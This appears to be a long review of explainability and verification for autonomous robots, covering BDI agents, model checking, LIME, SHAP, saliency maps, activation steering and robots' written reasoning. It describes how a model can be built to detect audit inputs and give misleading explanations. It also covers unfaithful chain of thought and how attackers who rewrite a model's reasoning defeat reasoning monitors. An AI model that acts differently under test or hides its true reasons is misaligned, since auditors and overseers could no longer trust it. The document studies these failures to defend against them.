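To see how much shorter contrastive explanations are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of goals and actions, each with at least 20 nodes. For each action, a program compared the length of the full explanation with that of the contrastive one for every possible alternative. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same as the full one grew.

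Winikoff also ran an online survey and analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation was that the robot had no mixer, and the full explanation added that its goals were to make pancake mix and pancakes. At the end, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation directly.

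| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Preference | People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two, with no significant preference in the other two |
| Quality and level of detail | No significant difference |
| Median trust, out of 5 | 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot; 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone |
| Feeling of understanding the system | Significantly higher in one scenario of six |
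| Confidence that the system acted correctly | Significantly higher in two scenarios of six |

The result for understanding is weak. Even if the type of explanation made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one significant result at the 5% level about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). The trust results are more consistent, but the robots in the scenarios behaved sensibly, so the survey cannot show whether contrastive explanations help people notice a bad decision.

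Giving explanations was also not clearly better than giving none. Median trust among people who received no explanation was 3.33 for the pancake robot and 3.5 for the drone, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

A contrastive explanation can also use the wrong alternative. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the software explained why the robot hadn't tossed it instead, so the explanation mentioned the spatula but not that the first side was cooked. Winikoff suggests letting users specify the alternative.

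The survey also illustrates the risk of translation errors. Software generated the reasons, but a person translated them into English. In two scenarios the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, yet the full explanation gave its task as guiding a rescuer. The error could be in the translation or in the underlying tree. Someone with only the English explanation could not have spotted it.

### Proving what the robot will never do

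An explanation covers one decision, but a certifier needs to know about all the decisions the robot might make. Model checking can help because it automatically searches every state a program can reach. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this for BDI agents. Each time the agent takes in information, AJPF supplies one possible combination of inputs, follows the consequences, then goes back and tries another.

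Only two beliefs matter for the delivery robot's decision, so there are four combinations:

| Believes the way ahead is blocked? | Believes the left is clear? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Swerve left |
| Yes | No | Stop |
| No | Yes | Carry on |
| No | No | Carry on |

The certifier wants to prove this property, in which □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes":

□(swerve left → B(left is clear))

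The robot swerves in only one of the four cases, and in that case it believes the left is clear, so the property holds. If "occupied" means "not clear", the robot never swerves to a side it believes is occupied.

A small change to the program can break a property that may seem too obvious to need a proof. Suppose the programmer makes the robot sound a warning before it swerves. GWENDOLEN checks a plan's condition when it selects the plan, not before each step. If the sensors detected somebody on the left during the warning, the agent could drop its belief that the left is clear and still swerve. A tester might never put a person there at that moment, but AJPF would try that case and report the sequence of events that leads to the error.

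AJPF would also find a problem if a laser scanner supplied the belief "clear" and a camera supplied "occupied". It would try the case where the agent holds both beliefs, and the robot would swerve. The programmer would then have to decide what the robot should do when its sensors disagree.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that AJPF checks the GWENDOLEN code that the robot will run. There is no separate model that could be out of date. The check happens before the robot starts work, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

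### Why the proof does not protect the patient

In this version of the accident, the robot hit the patient because its sensors had missed her and it falsely believed the left was clear. The explanation is still faithful, because that belief was one of the reasons the agent chose to swerve. The proof also holds, since the robot did not swerve to a side it believed was occupied.

To protect the patient, the certifier would have to prove a stronger property, without the B:

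□(swerve left → left is clear)

AJPF cannot prove from the agent's program that the left is really clear, because that depends on the corridor and the sensors. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues accept this limit in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They write that in an unpredictable world "we cannot show that an agent always does the right thing", but that it is possible to show that it acts for the right reasons.

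The weaker proof is still useful to the hospital because it rules out a program that turns left no matter what is there. The investigator can then concentrate on why the sensors missed her. If a neural network interpreted the camera images, finding out why will require other methods.

Luckcuck and colleagues propose an architecture that would make the false belief easier to investigate. All the robot's information goes to a "Central Executive", which contains a BDI agent and an Explainer. The Explainer stores raw sensor data alongside the beliefs the agent formed from it. It could therefore show a picture of the corridor next to the belief "the left is clear", and a person could see that the two didn't match.

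The Explainer would also answer questions about what the robot cannot do. For example, a rover patrols a store of radioactive waste and must keep its distance from the drums. If an inspector asked why it can't go to a point beside a drum, the Explainer would have the agent try the instruction in a "dry run", without moving, and would then report which rule prevents it. Hospital staff could ask in the same way why the robot can't swerve left when somebody is standing there. A dry run tests only one instruction in one situation, so it complements model checking but does not replace it. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system.

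### Publishing a robot's ethics

Programmers can also write ethical principles as explicit rules. An "ethical governor" is a component that restricts a robot's choices using such rules. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, describe a design in which the principles have a strict order, and the agent chooses the action that violates them least. The delivery robot might have three:

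1. Do not injure people.
2. Do not damage property.
3. Deliver on time.

If the robot had to hit either the trolley or the patient, it would hit the trolley. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, favour logical rules for programming such decisions because people can read them. They argue that even verified ethical behaviour does not justify trust unless the system can also explain its decisions.

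Charisi and colleagues suggest publishing these rules to regulators in a standard format, which they call an Ethics Markup Language. The robot would carry its ethics in a file protected against hackers, and a regulator could check the file against the relevant standard. The file would be far easier to check than a company's statement that it takes ethics seriously. The regulator would also need proof that the robot runs the rules in the file.

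The order of principles is only part of a robot's ethics. In the design that Charisi and colleagues describe, the agent relies on other software to identify which actions would violate which principles. If that software doesn't recognise the patient, the swerve counts as harmless and the rule against injuring people has no effect. The file should therefore also state how the robot detects people and how close it may come to them before it counts the situation as dangerous.

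### A robot that steps in front of another

Bremner and colleagues built and verified an ethical layer for a small humanoid robot. They used Asimov's laws of robotics as a test case, though they don't recommend them for real robots. The laws require a robot to keep people from harm, obey orders and protect itself, in that order of priority.

The layer sits between the software that proposes tasks and the software that carries them out. It works in four steps:

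1. It simulates each proposed task and predicts, for example, how close the person and the robot will come to danger.
2. If every proposal leaves the person too close to danger, it generates additional tasks, such as points where the robot could step into the person's path.
3. It compares all the options using the ordered rules and selects the best.
4. It logs the predictions, beliefs, rules and comparisons.

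The second step matters because a layer that can only veto actions can't make a robot help someone.

In the experiments, a second robot played the person and walked towards an object the researchers had designated as dangerous. The ethical robot considered five destinations: the two objects in the arena and three points on the other robot's path. Three of the five would have let the "person" get too close to danger. Of the other two, it chose the one that kept the ethical robot itself further from danger, and it blocked the "person's" way. When the "person" had ordered it to go to the dangerous object, it intervened first, then obeyed.

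Four cameras in the arena tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects, so the ethical robot did not have to locate them itself, which is the delivery robot's main problem. The ethical robot also assumed that the person would walk in a straight line towards an object, but a patient may not.

Bremner and colleagues then used AJPF to verify the layer's decisions against the three laws. The property for the first law was roughly that the robot never chooses a task if it predicts that another would leave the person in significantly less danger.

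| Options to compare | States searched | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, with added assumptions | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Adding one more option multiplied the number of states by about 1,400, even with the added assumptions. Without those assumptions, the three-option check had not finished after a week, and the researchers stopped it. A separate attempt to prove that the robot always chooses something also failed at first, because AJPF had included impossible inputs in which the first option was better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first, leaving no best option. After the researchers excluded these inputs, the proof succeeded in about three days. They consider three options enough because the layer generates three additional tasks, but the robot in the rescue experiment compared five.

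An added assumption could be wrong on a real ward. Bremner and colleagues therefore point to a method in which a monitor checks the assumptions while the robot runs and detects when the proof no longer applies. The delivery robot could then stop. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019) deposited the verification files in the University of Liverpool's public catalogue under the same title as the paper, so outsiders can start checking the work there.

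The thresholds also affect the robot's ethics. In most of the experiments, the ethical robot treated anything within 1.5 metres of the dangerous object as too close. In the last one, the researchers reduced this to 1 metre and added a rule that favoured arriving early at the meeting point. The robot then stopped the "person" much closer to the danger. A published list of the three laws would not have revealed this difference, because the robot still obeyed them.

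### Can a small verified layer supervise a neural network?

Few of today's most capable robots make decisions this way. Many rely on neural networks, and one that turns camera images directly into movements may have no stored statement "the left is clear" to look up. The evidence for BDI explanations comes largely from prototypes, surveys and laboratory demonstrations. Programmers also have to write down whatever common sense the rules require, which gets harder as the robot's surroundings become more varied. Charisi and colleagues themselves expected that fully verifying a complete, complex system would be unrealistic.

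But a BDI agent can be just one part of the robot. A neural network could propose movements while a small, explicitly programmed layer decides whether to allow them. Because the layer is separate, engineers can verify it without verifying the network. Luckcuck and colleagues give neural networks a smaller role, such as classifying images, and leave the main decisions to the BDI agent. Charisi and colleagues suggest using fixed rules where someone might die and learned preferences for matters such as the owner's autonomy. Some learning methods also produce readable rules. Dyoub and colleagues describe systems that learn ethical principles from examples and express them as logic, including one that decides when to remind a patient to take her medicine.

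A supervisory layer would make a robot safer, but it would explain less than a complete BDI agent. Suppose a network proposes that the delivery robot swerve left, and the layer allows the swerve because it believes the left is clear. The layer can faithfully explain why it allowed the swerve, but not why the network proposed swerving instead of stopping. If the layer blocks the swerve and stops the robot, it can completely explain the stop. A layer that compares several proposals, as Bremner and colleagues' does, can also explain why it chose one over the others.

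The layer still depends on perception, but its designers can make it more cautious. Someone may be on the left even if the camera detects nobody there. The layer could also require a laser scanner to measure free space on that side, and stop the robot if the two readings conflict. This might have saved the patient, although both sensors could still have missed her.

A decision layer is a good candidate for formal proof because it can be small and its rules are explicit. A general proof about how the layer ranks its options could avoid searching millions of combinations. People would still have to choose which properties to prove. A rule such as "Never swerve towards a side you believe is occupied" is easy to write in logic. A proof about detecting patients with walking frames would need a specification of what every such patient will look like to a camera, which is much harder to write.

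## Can explanation tools show why a neural network made a robot act?

Explanation tools can show which parts of a camera picture affected a neural network's output, but usually not how the network used them to produce a movement. Engineers can learn more about this by changing the values inside the network and watching what the robot does. These experiments are recent, and their results differ from one network to another.

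A BDI agent has plans with conditions that other software can look up, but a neural network does not. The network turns a picture into numbers, combines them using its weights and passes the results, called activations, from layer to layer until the last layer produces a command. Training only makes the commands resemble those in the examples, so no weight or activation has to stand for "the left is clear".

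Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. One such model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, has about 3 billion weights and produces 50 movements at a time.

LIME and SHAP, the tools that Farooq and Iqbal recommend for neural networks, change the input, record how the output changes and summarise the pattern, without examining the inside of the network.

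### LIME: a simple model of one decision

No short formula can describe what a large network does with every possible picture. But a short formula may match the network closely for pictures that are almost the same, much as a straight line matches a short stretch of a curve. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on this idea. For the delivery robot, it would work like this:

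1. Divide the corridor picture into patches, such as the trolley, the wall and the floor on the left.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its score for swerving left.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the score by adding up a weight for each visible patch. Copies that are closer to the original picture count for more.

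The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the network, and π measures how close each copy is to the original. L is *g*'s error in predicting the network's scores, weighted by π. Ω penalizes complexity so that the explanation stays short enough to read.

LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was right 94% of the time on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in the headers of many atheist posts. A developer who saw only the accuracy figure might have trusted the program.

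Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME has limits. If the network's score changes abruptly even among very similar pictures, no formula that only adds up weights will be faithful to it. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing users the result. LIME also can't express a reason that isn't tied to a particular patch of the picture, such as the brownish tint that might lead a network to label a photograph "retro". Because LIME uses random samples, its explanations also have some uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook.

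LIME also doesn't show the hospital whether the robot would still have turned left if somebody had been standing there, because it tests how the network responds when the floor on the left is greyed out. The network may respond to a grey shape on the floor as it would to an obstacle, or in some way that no real corridor would produce.

### SHAP: dividing up a braking score

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides a model's output among the features of its input. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members according to what each contributes.

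Suppose a network gives the delivery robot a braking score between 0 and 1, and only two features matter. The score is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.6 with "obstacle near" alone, 0.2 with "floor wet" alone and 0.9 with both. Together, the features raise the score by 0.8, but how much each contributes depends on which is added first. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution across both orders.

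| Order | Rise from "obstacle near" | Rise from "floor wet" |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle first, then wet floor | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Wet floor first, then obstacle | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The obstacle therefore gets 0.6 and the wet floor 0.2, which add up to the rise of 0.8. For *M* features, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*M* − |S| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(S with *i*) − *f*(S) ]

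The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. With two features, both weights are ½, which gives the averages in the table.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to assign numbers to features that meets three conditions. The numbers and the starting score add up to the output. An absent feature gets zero. If the network changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its number does not fall.

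This theorem shows that the division is consistent, but not how the network computed the score. A second network could have scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the same four cases, and its Shapley values would also be 0.6 and 0.2. In this network a wet floor always adds 0.2, whereas in the original it adds 0.1 when the way is clear and 0.3 when an obstacle is near. The Shapley values don't show this difference, which an engineer would need to know to understand how the robot brakes on wet floors.

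Two networks with identical scores in all four cases could still work differently. One might detect a wet floor from its shine and the other from the yellow warning sign that cleaners put out. If the cleaners forgot the sign, only the first network would detect the wet floor.

Unlike the network in the example, a real network needs a complete picture, so SHAP has to replace any feature it removes, typically with values from other examples. In practice it often treats the features as independent, which can produce combinations that never occur, such as a warning sign on a floor that nobody has mopped. Thirty patches also have more than a billion possible combinations, so SHAP has to estimate each patch's contribution from a sample of them.

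LIME and SHAP explain one output at a time, but a swerve is a series of commands that depend on changing sensor readings. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* argues that transparency for robots has to cover such decisions as well as static outputs. An investigator could run either tool on every picture from the second before the accident, but would then have to work out which explanations mattered.

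### How researchers exposed unfaithful explanations

A third kind of tool, the saliency map, highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the network's output. The simplest version calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The maps often look convincing, with the bright areas outlining the object the network identified.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back, and redrew the map after each step. By the end, this had erased everything the network had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. In a second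 test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures.

Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. Outlines look like a good explanation because people expect the network to have used the object's shape. Simple gradient maps and GradCAM, which produces a coarser heat map, passed both tests.

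The later paper *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers* (2025), which studies networks that label road scenes, notes that some layers of an oversized network may contribute little to the output, so a faithful map might barely change when those layers are changed. Passing the test is also weak evidence, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong things.

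Those failures were accidental, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer could deliberately make the tools give misleading explanations. They started with a program that labelled defendants as likely to reoffend purely because they were African American. The data came from 6,172 people in Florida who had been scored by COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending.

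LIME and SHAP test a program on altered inputs, and these look different from real data. The researchers therefore trained a detector to recognise altered inputs and added a second, harmless program:

- If the input looks real, decide by race.
- If the input looks altered, decide by an irrelevant feature.

LIME ranked the irrelevant feature as most important, instead of race, in every test case, although the combined program made exactly the same decisions about real defendants as the racist one. SHAP was harder to fool. It ranked another feature above race in 84% of cases, and the combined program made the same decision as the racist one for 91% of real defendants.

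A robot manufacturer could try the same trick. The delivery robot might always swerve left in real corridors, but base its decision on what was on the left whenever a picture contained grey patches. LIME would then support the explanation that the corridor was clear. The trick depends on recognising the test, and it failed when the detector was inaccurate. Programs built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an assessor could use several tools without announcing which. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a technical defence, but the best defence for a robot may be to put a real person or a dummy on the left of a real corridor, because the software would have far fewer signs of a test to detect.

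### What tests on driving software have found

Recent tests on driving software check whether the parts of an image highlighted by an explanation tool actually affect the steering. *SPHINX* (2026) masks the regions its explanation marks as most important, runs the driving policy again and compares the steering. Masking clearly changed the steering in the early and middle parts of the drive, but made little difference once the car was making a hard turn. The researchers attribute the weaker effect to the overall shape of the scene becoming the main influence on the steering.

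This is much better evidence than a convincing heat map, and the researchers conclude that their explanations capture the causes of the car's behaviour. The result for the hard turn suggests a narrower conclusion, because a highlighted region could disappear without affecting the steering, so it was not what kept the car turning. Similarly, an explanation of the delivery robot's swerve based on a picture from halfway through might miss whatever started it.

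The results also depend on the size of the masked areas and what fills them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, summarises earlier work in which filling the areas with a fixed value distorted the results. A careful tester would therefore try several kinds of filling, and would also mask regions of the same size that the explanation did not highlight, to check that this changes the network's output less.

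Other findings on driving are mixed. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites research in which GradCAM, one of the methods that passed the 2018 tests, sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving software had not used. It proposes software that gives a verbal reason with each action, but this helps only if the reasoning determines the action. *Smaller is Better* (2025) found that pruning, or removing some of a network's weights, made saliency maps for traffic signs more faithful. This is encouraging for vehicles, where smaller networks are also easier to run, but recognising a sign is much simpler than deciding how to move.

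### Should robots use readable models instead?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that adding explanations to opaque models is the wrong approach when a mistake could ruin or end somebody's life. An explanation produced by a separate method may not match the model's computation, and having one makes it easier to keep using a model that nobody understands. Rudin wants developers to build models that people can read directly. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches the computation.

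The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee wrote that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin disputes that this is a general rule. She cites a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that any high-stakes decision needs a black box, and criticizes most people who use machine learning for not trying to build a readable model.

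The COMPAS example is persuasive for data in which every column already means something to a person. A rule can use "three previous offences" directly. A camera picture consists of millions of brightness values, and a rule based on individual values, such as "if pixel 40,312 is darker than 87", would not be useful. A system must first turn the pixels into a description such as "a person with a walking frame" before a readable rule can use them, and at present that system is nearly always a neural network.

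*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a more readable image classifier, designed to show how much each patch of a picture contributes to the label. Its maps of these contributions changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, so they passed the kind of test that Guided Backpropagation failed. But a patch map does not show what the network found in the patch. A robot also has to produce a continuous stream of movements rather than a label, and no readable model yet seems able to follow spoken instructions and handle varied objects as a vision-language-action model can.

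Rudin's argument therefore applies to part of the delivery robot. The decision to swerve or stop could follow readable rules, as it does in a BDI agent or a supervisory layer, and a manufacturer who uses a network for that decision should have to justify the choice. The step that turns a camera picture into "the left is clear" will probably remain opaque, and that step failed when the robot missed the patient.

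### Changing the network from the inside

Researchers can also study the activations themselves, often by training a small program, called a probe, to read some piece of information from them. If a probe can determine from the activations whether the left side is clear, the network has that information but may not use it.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) showed that a robot model contained information about its instructions, since their probes could tell what kind it had been given more than 99% of the time. Yet when they instructed π0.5 in simulation *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials, so "not" had no visible effect on the robot. The instruction mattered much more when the scene left several tasks open. In one such set of tasks, success fell from 92.6% to 5.8% when the researchers left the instruction blank.

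To find out whether the robot uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same. Suppose one activation in the delivery robot's network is high whenever the robot turns left. The activation might cause the turn, or it might respond to the trolleys that are usually there when the robot turns. If an engineer lowers the activation while the camera picture stays the same, and the robot stops turning left, the activation contributed to the turn. The engineer should also change randomly chosen activations by the same amount, because almost any large disturbance could affect the movement.

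In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons, the small units inside a network, that they could link to words such as "slow" or "low", and then forced groups of them to fixed values. When a real robot arm carried a toy penguin, raising the values of the "low" group gave the lowest path. In another task, raising the values of the "slow" group made the model propose slower movements, although the arm did not carry them out. Changing random groups made little difference, which suggests that the words were a reasonable guide to what the neurons did.

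The opposite groups, "high" and "fast", also had almost no effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have treated its normal movements as high and fast. They also warn that a label can be misleading. One group might combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and the difference is important for a robot near patients.

Grant and colleagues replaced far more of the computation. They recorded activations while π0.5 did one task, then inserted them while it processed a different scene and instruction. In simulation, the robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They repeated the experiment on a real arm with two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The table shows how often the arm did the task it had not been told to do.

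| What the researchers inserted | Told to move the toy, but stacked the blocks | Told to stack the blocks, but moved the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random values of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The high success rate is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers inserted the activations into two layers near the output, where the network has probably determined most of the movement. The more informative trials were those in which they moved the toy or block 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In all 50, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air, or picked up the wrong block if one was there. The inserted activations therefore specified a location rather than an object.

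This could expose a false explanation such as "I reached there because the toy was there", which sounds right whenever the toy is in its usual place. Without inserted activations, the real arm went to the object's new position, so earlier parts of the network must have updated the target. The experiment therefore does not show that π0.5 normally ignores where things are. The model performs less well in simulation. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which it succeeded at most 38% of the time after objects were moved slightly.

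### What these experiments still miss

Results from one model may not hold for another. The same insertion method made the robot follow the recorded task only 57% of the time with GR00T N1.5, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, and 52% with SmolVLA, a smaller model. A certifier could not approve one robot based on experiments on another, and might have to repeat the experiments after a software update.

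An experiment that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues switched off single features, which are patterns of activations that they had linked to particular objects or movements. This made no difference in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried, depending on the model. The likely reason is that networks store the same information in several places. An engineer who switched off one "person on the left" feature and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the robot ignores people on the left.

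Inserting activations can also put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. In one of the two layers, only 0.4% of the inserted activations fell within the range that covers 95% of natural ones. Grant and colleagues answer that random values were at least as unusual but did not produce the other task's behavior. This is good evidence against the idea that any disturbance would have the same effect, but it does not guarantee that the network works the same way without interference.

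Running the network again for every change takes a lot of computing, so researchers often estimate the effects mathematically from a few runs. An audit that uses these estimates needs to check them against real interventions, because they can be accurate for one model and nearly worthless for another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, made this comparison on two models. The correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.09 for π0.5, which is close to none. When the researchers reversed directions in the instruction, such as "left" and "right", the estimates for π0.5 pointed the opposite way from the real effects.

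Wulff and Cangelosi also found that both models reacted strongly to reversed directions but much less to the name of an object that was not in the scene. They note that this shows where language influences the movement, not whether the model interprets the language correctly. For example, a robot could react strongly to the word "left" and still go the wrong way.

To use these methods after an accident, investigators would need to rerun the network with the same weights, camera pictures and instruction that the delivery robot had. Models such as π0.5 and GR00T build each movement by starting from random numbers and refining them, so investigators would need those numbers too. Grant and colleagues reused the original random numbers in their experiments on the real arm. A recorder for such a robot should store the numbers, or the starting value that generated them, along with the exact version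 of the software. Otherwise the rerun might produce a different swerve, or none.

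## When a robot states its reasoning in words, does that reasoning drive its actions?

A robot's stated reasoning sometimes drives its actions, but usually only in part. When researchers edited one robot model's written reasoning, the robot's behaviour changed, but it still completed about three-quarters of its tasks when the reasoning named the wrong objects. Other models depend on their written reasoning more or less than this one does, so each model needs to be tested separately.

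### How a robot writes a plan and then moves

Some vision-language-action models write text before they produce a movement. Researchers call this text an embodied chain of thought, after the chain of thought that chatbots write before they answer. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, describe the original method, in which the model writes the following before each movement:

1. The task, in different words.
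2. A plan for the whole task.
3. The part of the plan to do now.
4. The next movement, described in words.
5. Features of the picture, such as the objects in view.

The model then produces the numbers that control the motors. Everything it has written becomes part of its input, so the text can influence the movement. But the input still includes the picture and the instruction, and the network can use them directly, whatever the text contains.

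Before it moves, the delivery robot might write "A trolley is blocking the corridor. The left side is clear. Swerve left." This text appears to provide a "why" function in plain language without a separate explanation tool. A robot that displayed it on request would seem to reach level 3 for users under IEEE 7001.

People can also correct a robot's stated reasoning. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method's inventors rewrote it using human feedback. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

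Writing out the reasoning takes time, however. On a single graphics card, the original method needed about 5 seconds for each step, and the delivery robot had perhaps one second before it hit the patient. Duan and colleagues cut the delay to about 0.7 seconds by reusing earlier text and updating it in the background. This works because the text changes slowly: on average, only 8.4% of the plan changed from one step to the next. But a robot built this way could swerve while its latest text dated from before the trolley appeared. An investigator would need to know which text the network was using when the robot swerved, so the recorder should store both the text and when the network used it.

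General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested such models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid. Each model practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with only its notes and code from practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano and fitting parts on a conveyor. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

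These models operate the robot by writing and running code. The robot executes the code, so the code causes its movement. But, as with the delivery robot, it is uncertain whether a model's stated reasons explain why it wrote that code.

### What chatbots leave out

The same problem appears in language models that have no body. A model might choose answer B because a note in the question hints at it, then write a derivation that never mentions the note. A researcher could expose this by deleting the note and asking again.

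*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025. Arcuschin and others found unfaithful reasoning in natural settings, not just in tests designed to provoke it, and Zaman and Srivastava showed that many measures of faithfulness are poor at identifying causes. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) draws on studies from 2025 and 2026 in which training that rewarded models for correct answers improved their accuracy but did not reliably make their reasoning faithful.

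Trinh and colleagues describe more encouraging evidence from a 2025 study by Emmons and others, who argue that if a model cannot solve a problem without writing down its working, the important steps have to appear in the text. When Emmons and others forced a wrong step into the text, the final answer changed to match. Shiromani and Richter (2026) are more pessimistic about relying on this for safety. They found that when an attacker can rewrite a model's reasoning, programs that monitor the reasoning can perform well on average but fail on exactly the inputs where no other safeguard would catch the problem.

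The argument from necessity gives little reason to think that the delivery robot's stated reasoning drives its actions. Vision-language-action models can already steer robots without writing anything, so a network probably does not need written reasoning to get round a trolley.

### Three questions about one sentence

A robot's written reasoning can be wrong in three separate ways, and each needs its own comparison.

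| Question | What to compare | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the movement match the words? | The text and the movement | The robot writes "swerve left" and goes straight on |
| Do the words match the scene? | The text and the corridor | The robot writes "the left side is clear" when a patient is there |
| Did the words cause the movement? | The movements before and after someone edits the text | The robot still swerves when its text has been changed to "stop" |

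In the accident, the robot wrote "swerve left" and swerved left, but what it wrote did not match the scene. Neither fact shows whether the words caused the swerve.

### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses whether a robot's movements match what it writes. A robot arm might correctly write that it should pick up the soup, then grasp the cream cheese. In one set of familiar tasks, the text was right every time, and most failures came from the movements.

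Their method adds a check before the robot moves:

1. The model writes the next step of its plan.
2. It generates ten possible sequences of movements.
3. A simulator predicts the result of each.
4. A separate AI model, GPT-4o, compares each predicted result with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% on new combinations of them. With a changed background and camera angle, the robot succeeded 45% of the time, and the method beat the next best by over 17%.

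All these experiments were in simulation, where copies of the same simulator could predict the results very accurately. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital replica of them. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, particularly about fine contact between the gripper and an object. Choosing among the ten sequences cannot help if all of them are bad.

Wu and colleagues call the mismatch a lack of faithfulness, but their method would also work on a network that ignored its own text. Such a network could produce ten random movements, and the checker could choose the one that fitted the plan. The text would still have some control over the robot's actions through the checker, which should reject every swerve if the plan is to stop. This resembles the supervisory layer for neural networks described earlier. The robot could truthfully report that it carried out a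 movement because it fitted the plan, but it could not truthfully say why it wrote that plan.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Duan and colleagues tested whether the text affects the movement. They stopped the model after only some of its reasoning steps, forced it to act, and compared the result with its movement after the full text. If *A* is the movement after all the reasoning and *Aᵢ* is the movement after the first *i* steps, the score is

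AFᵢ = ‖*Aᵢ* − *A*‖₁

which means adding up the differences between the corresponding numbers, ignoring minus signs. Suppose the delivery robot's full reasoning leads to a forward speed of 0.2 and a left turn of 0.6. If it chooses 0.3 and 0.5 with no reasoning at all, the score is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If it goes straight on at 0.8, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. A higher score suggests that the missing text mattered more.

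When the model skipped all its reasoning, the score was "notably low", so the robot moved much as it did with the full text. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because they built on OpenVLA, which had learned to act without writing anything. The version that updates its text in the background generally scored lower than the original, probably because the text lags behind the movements.

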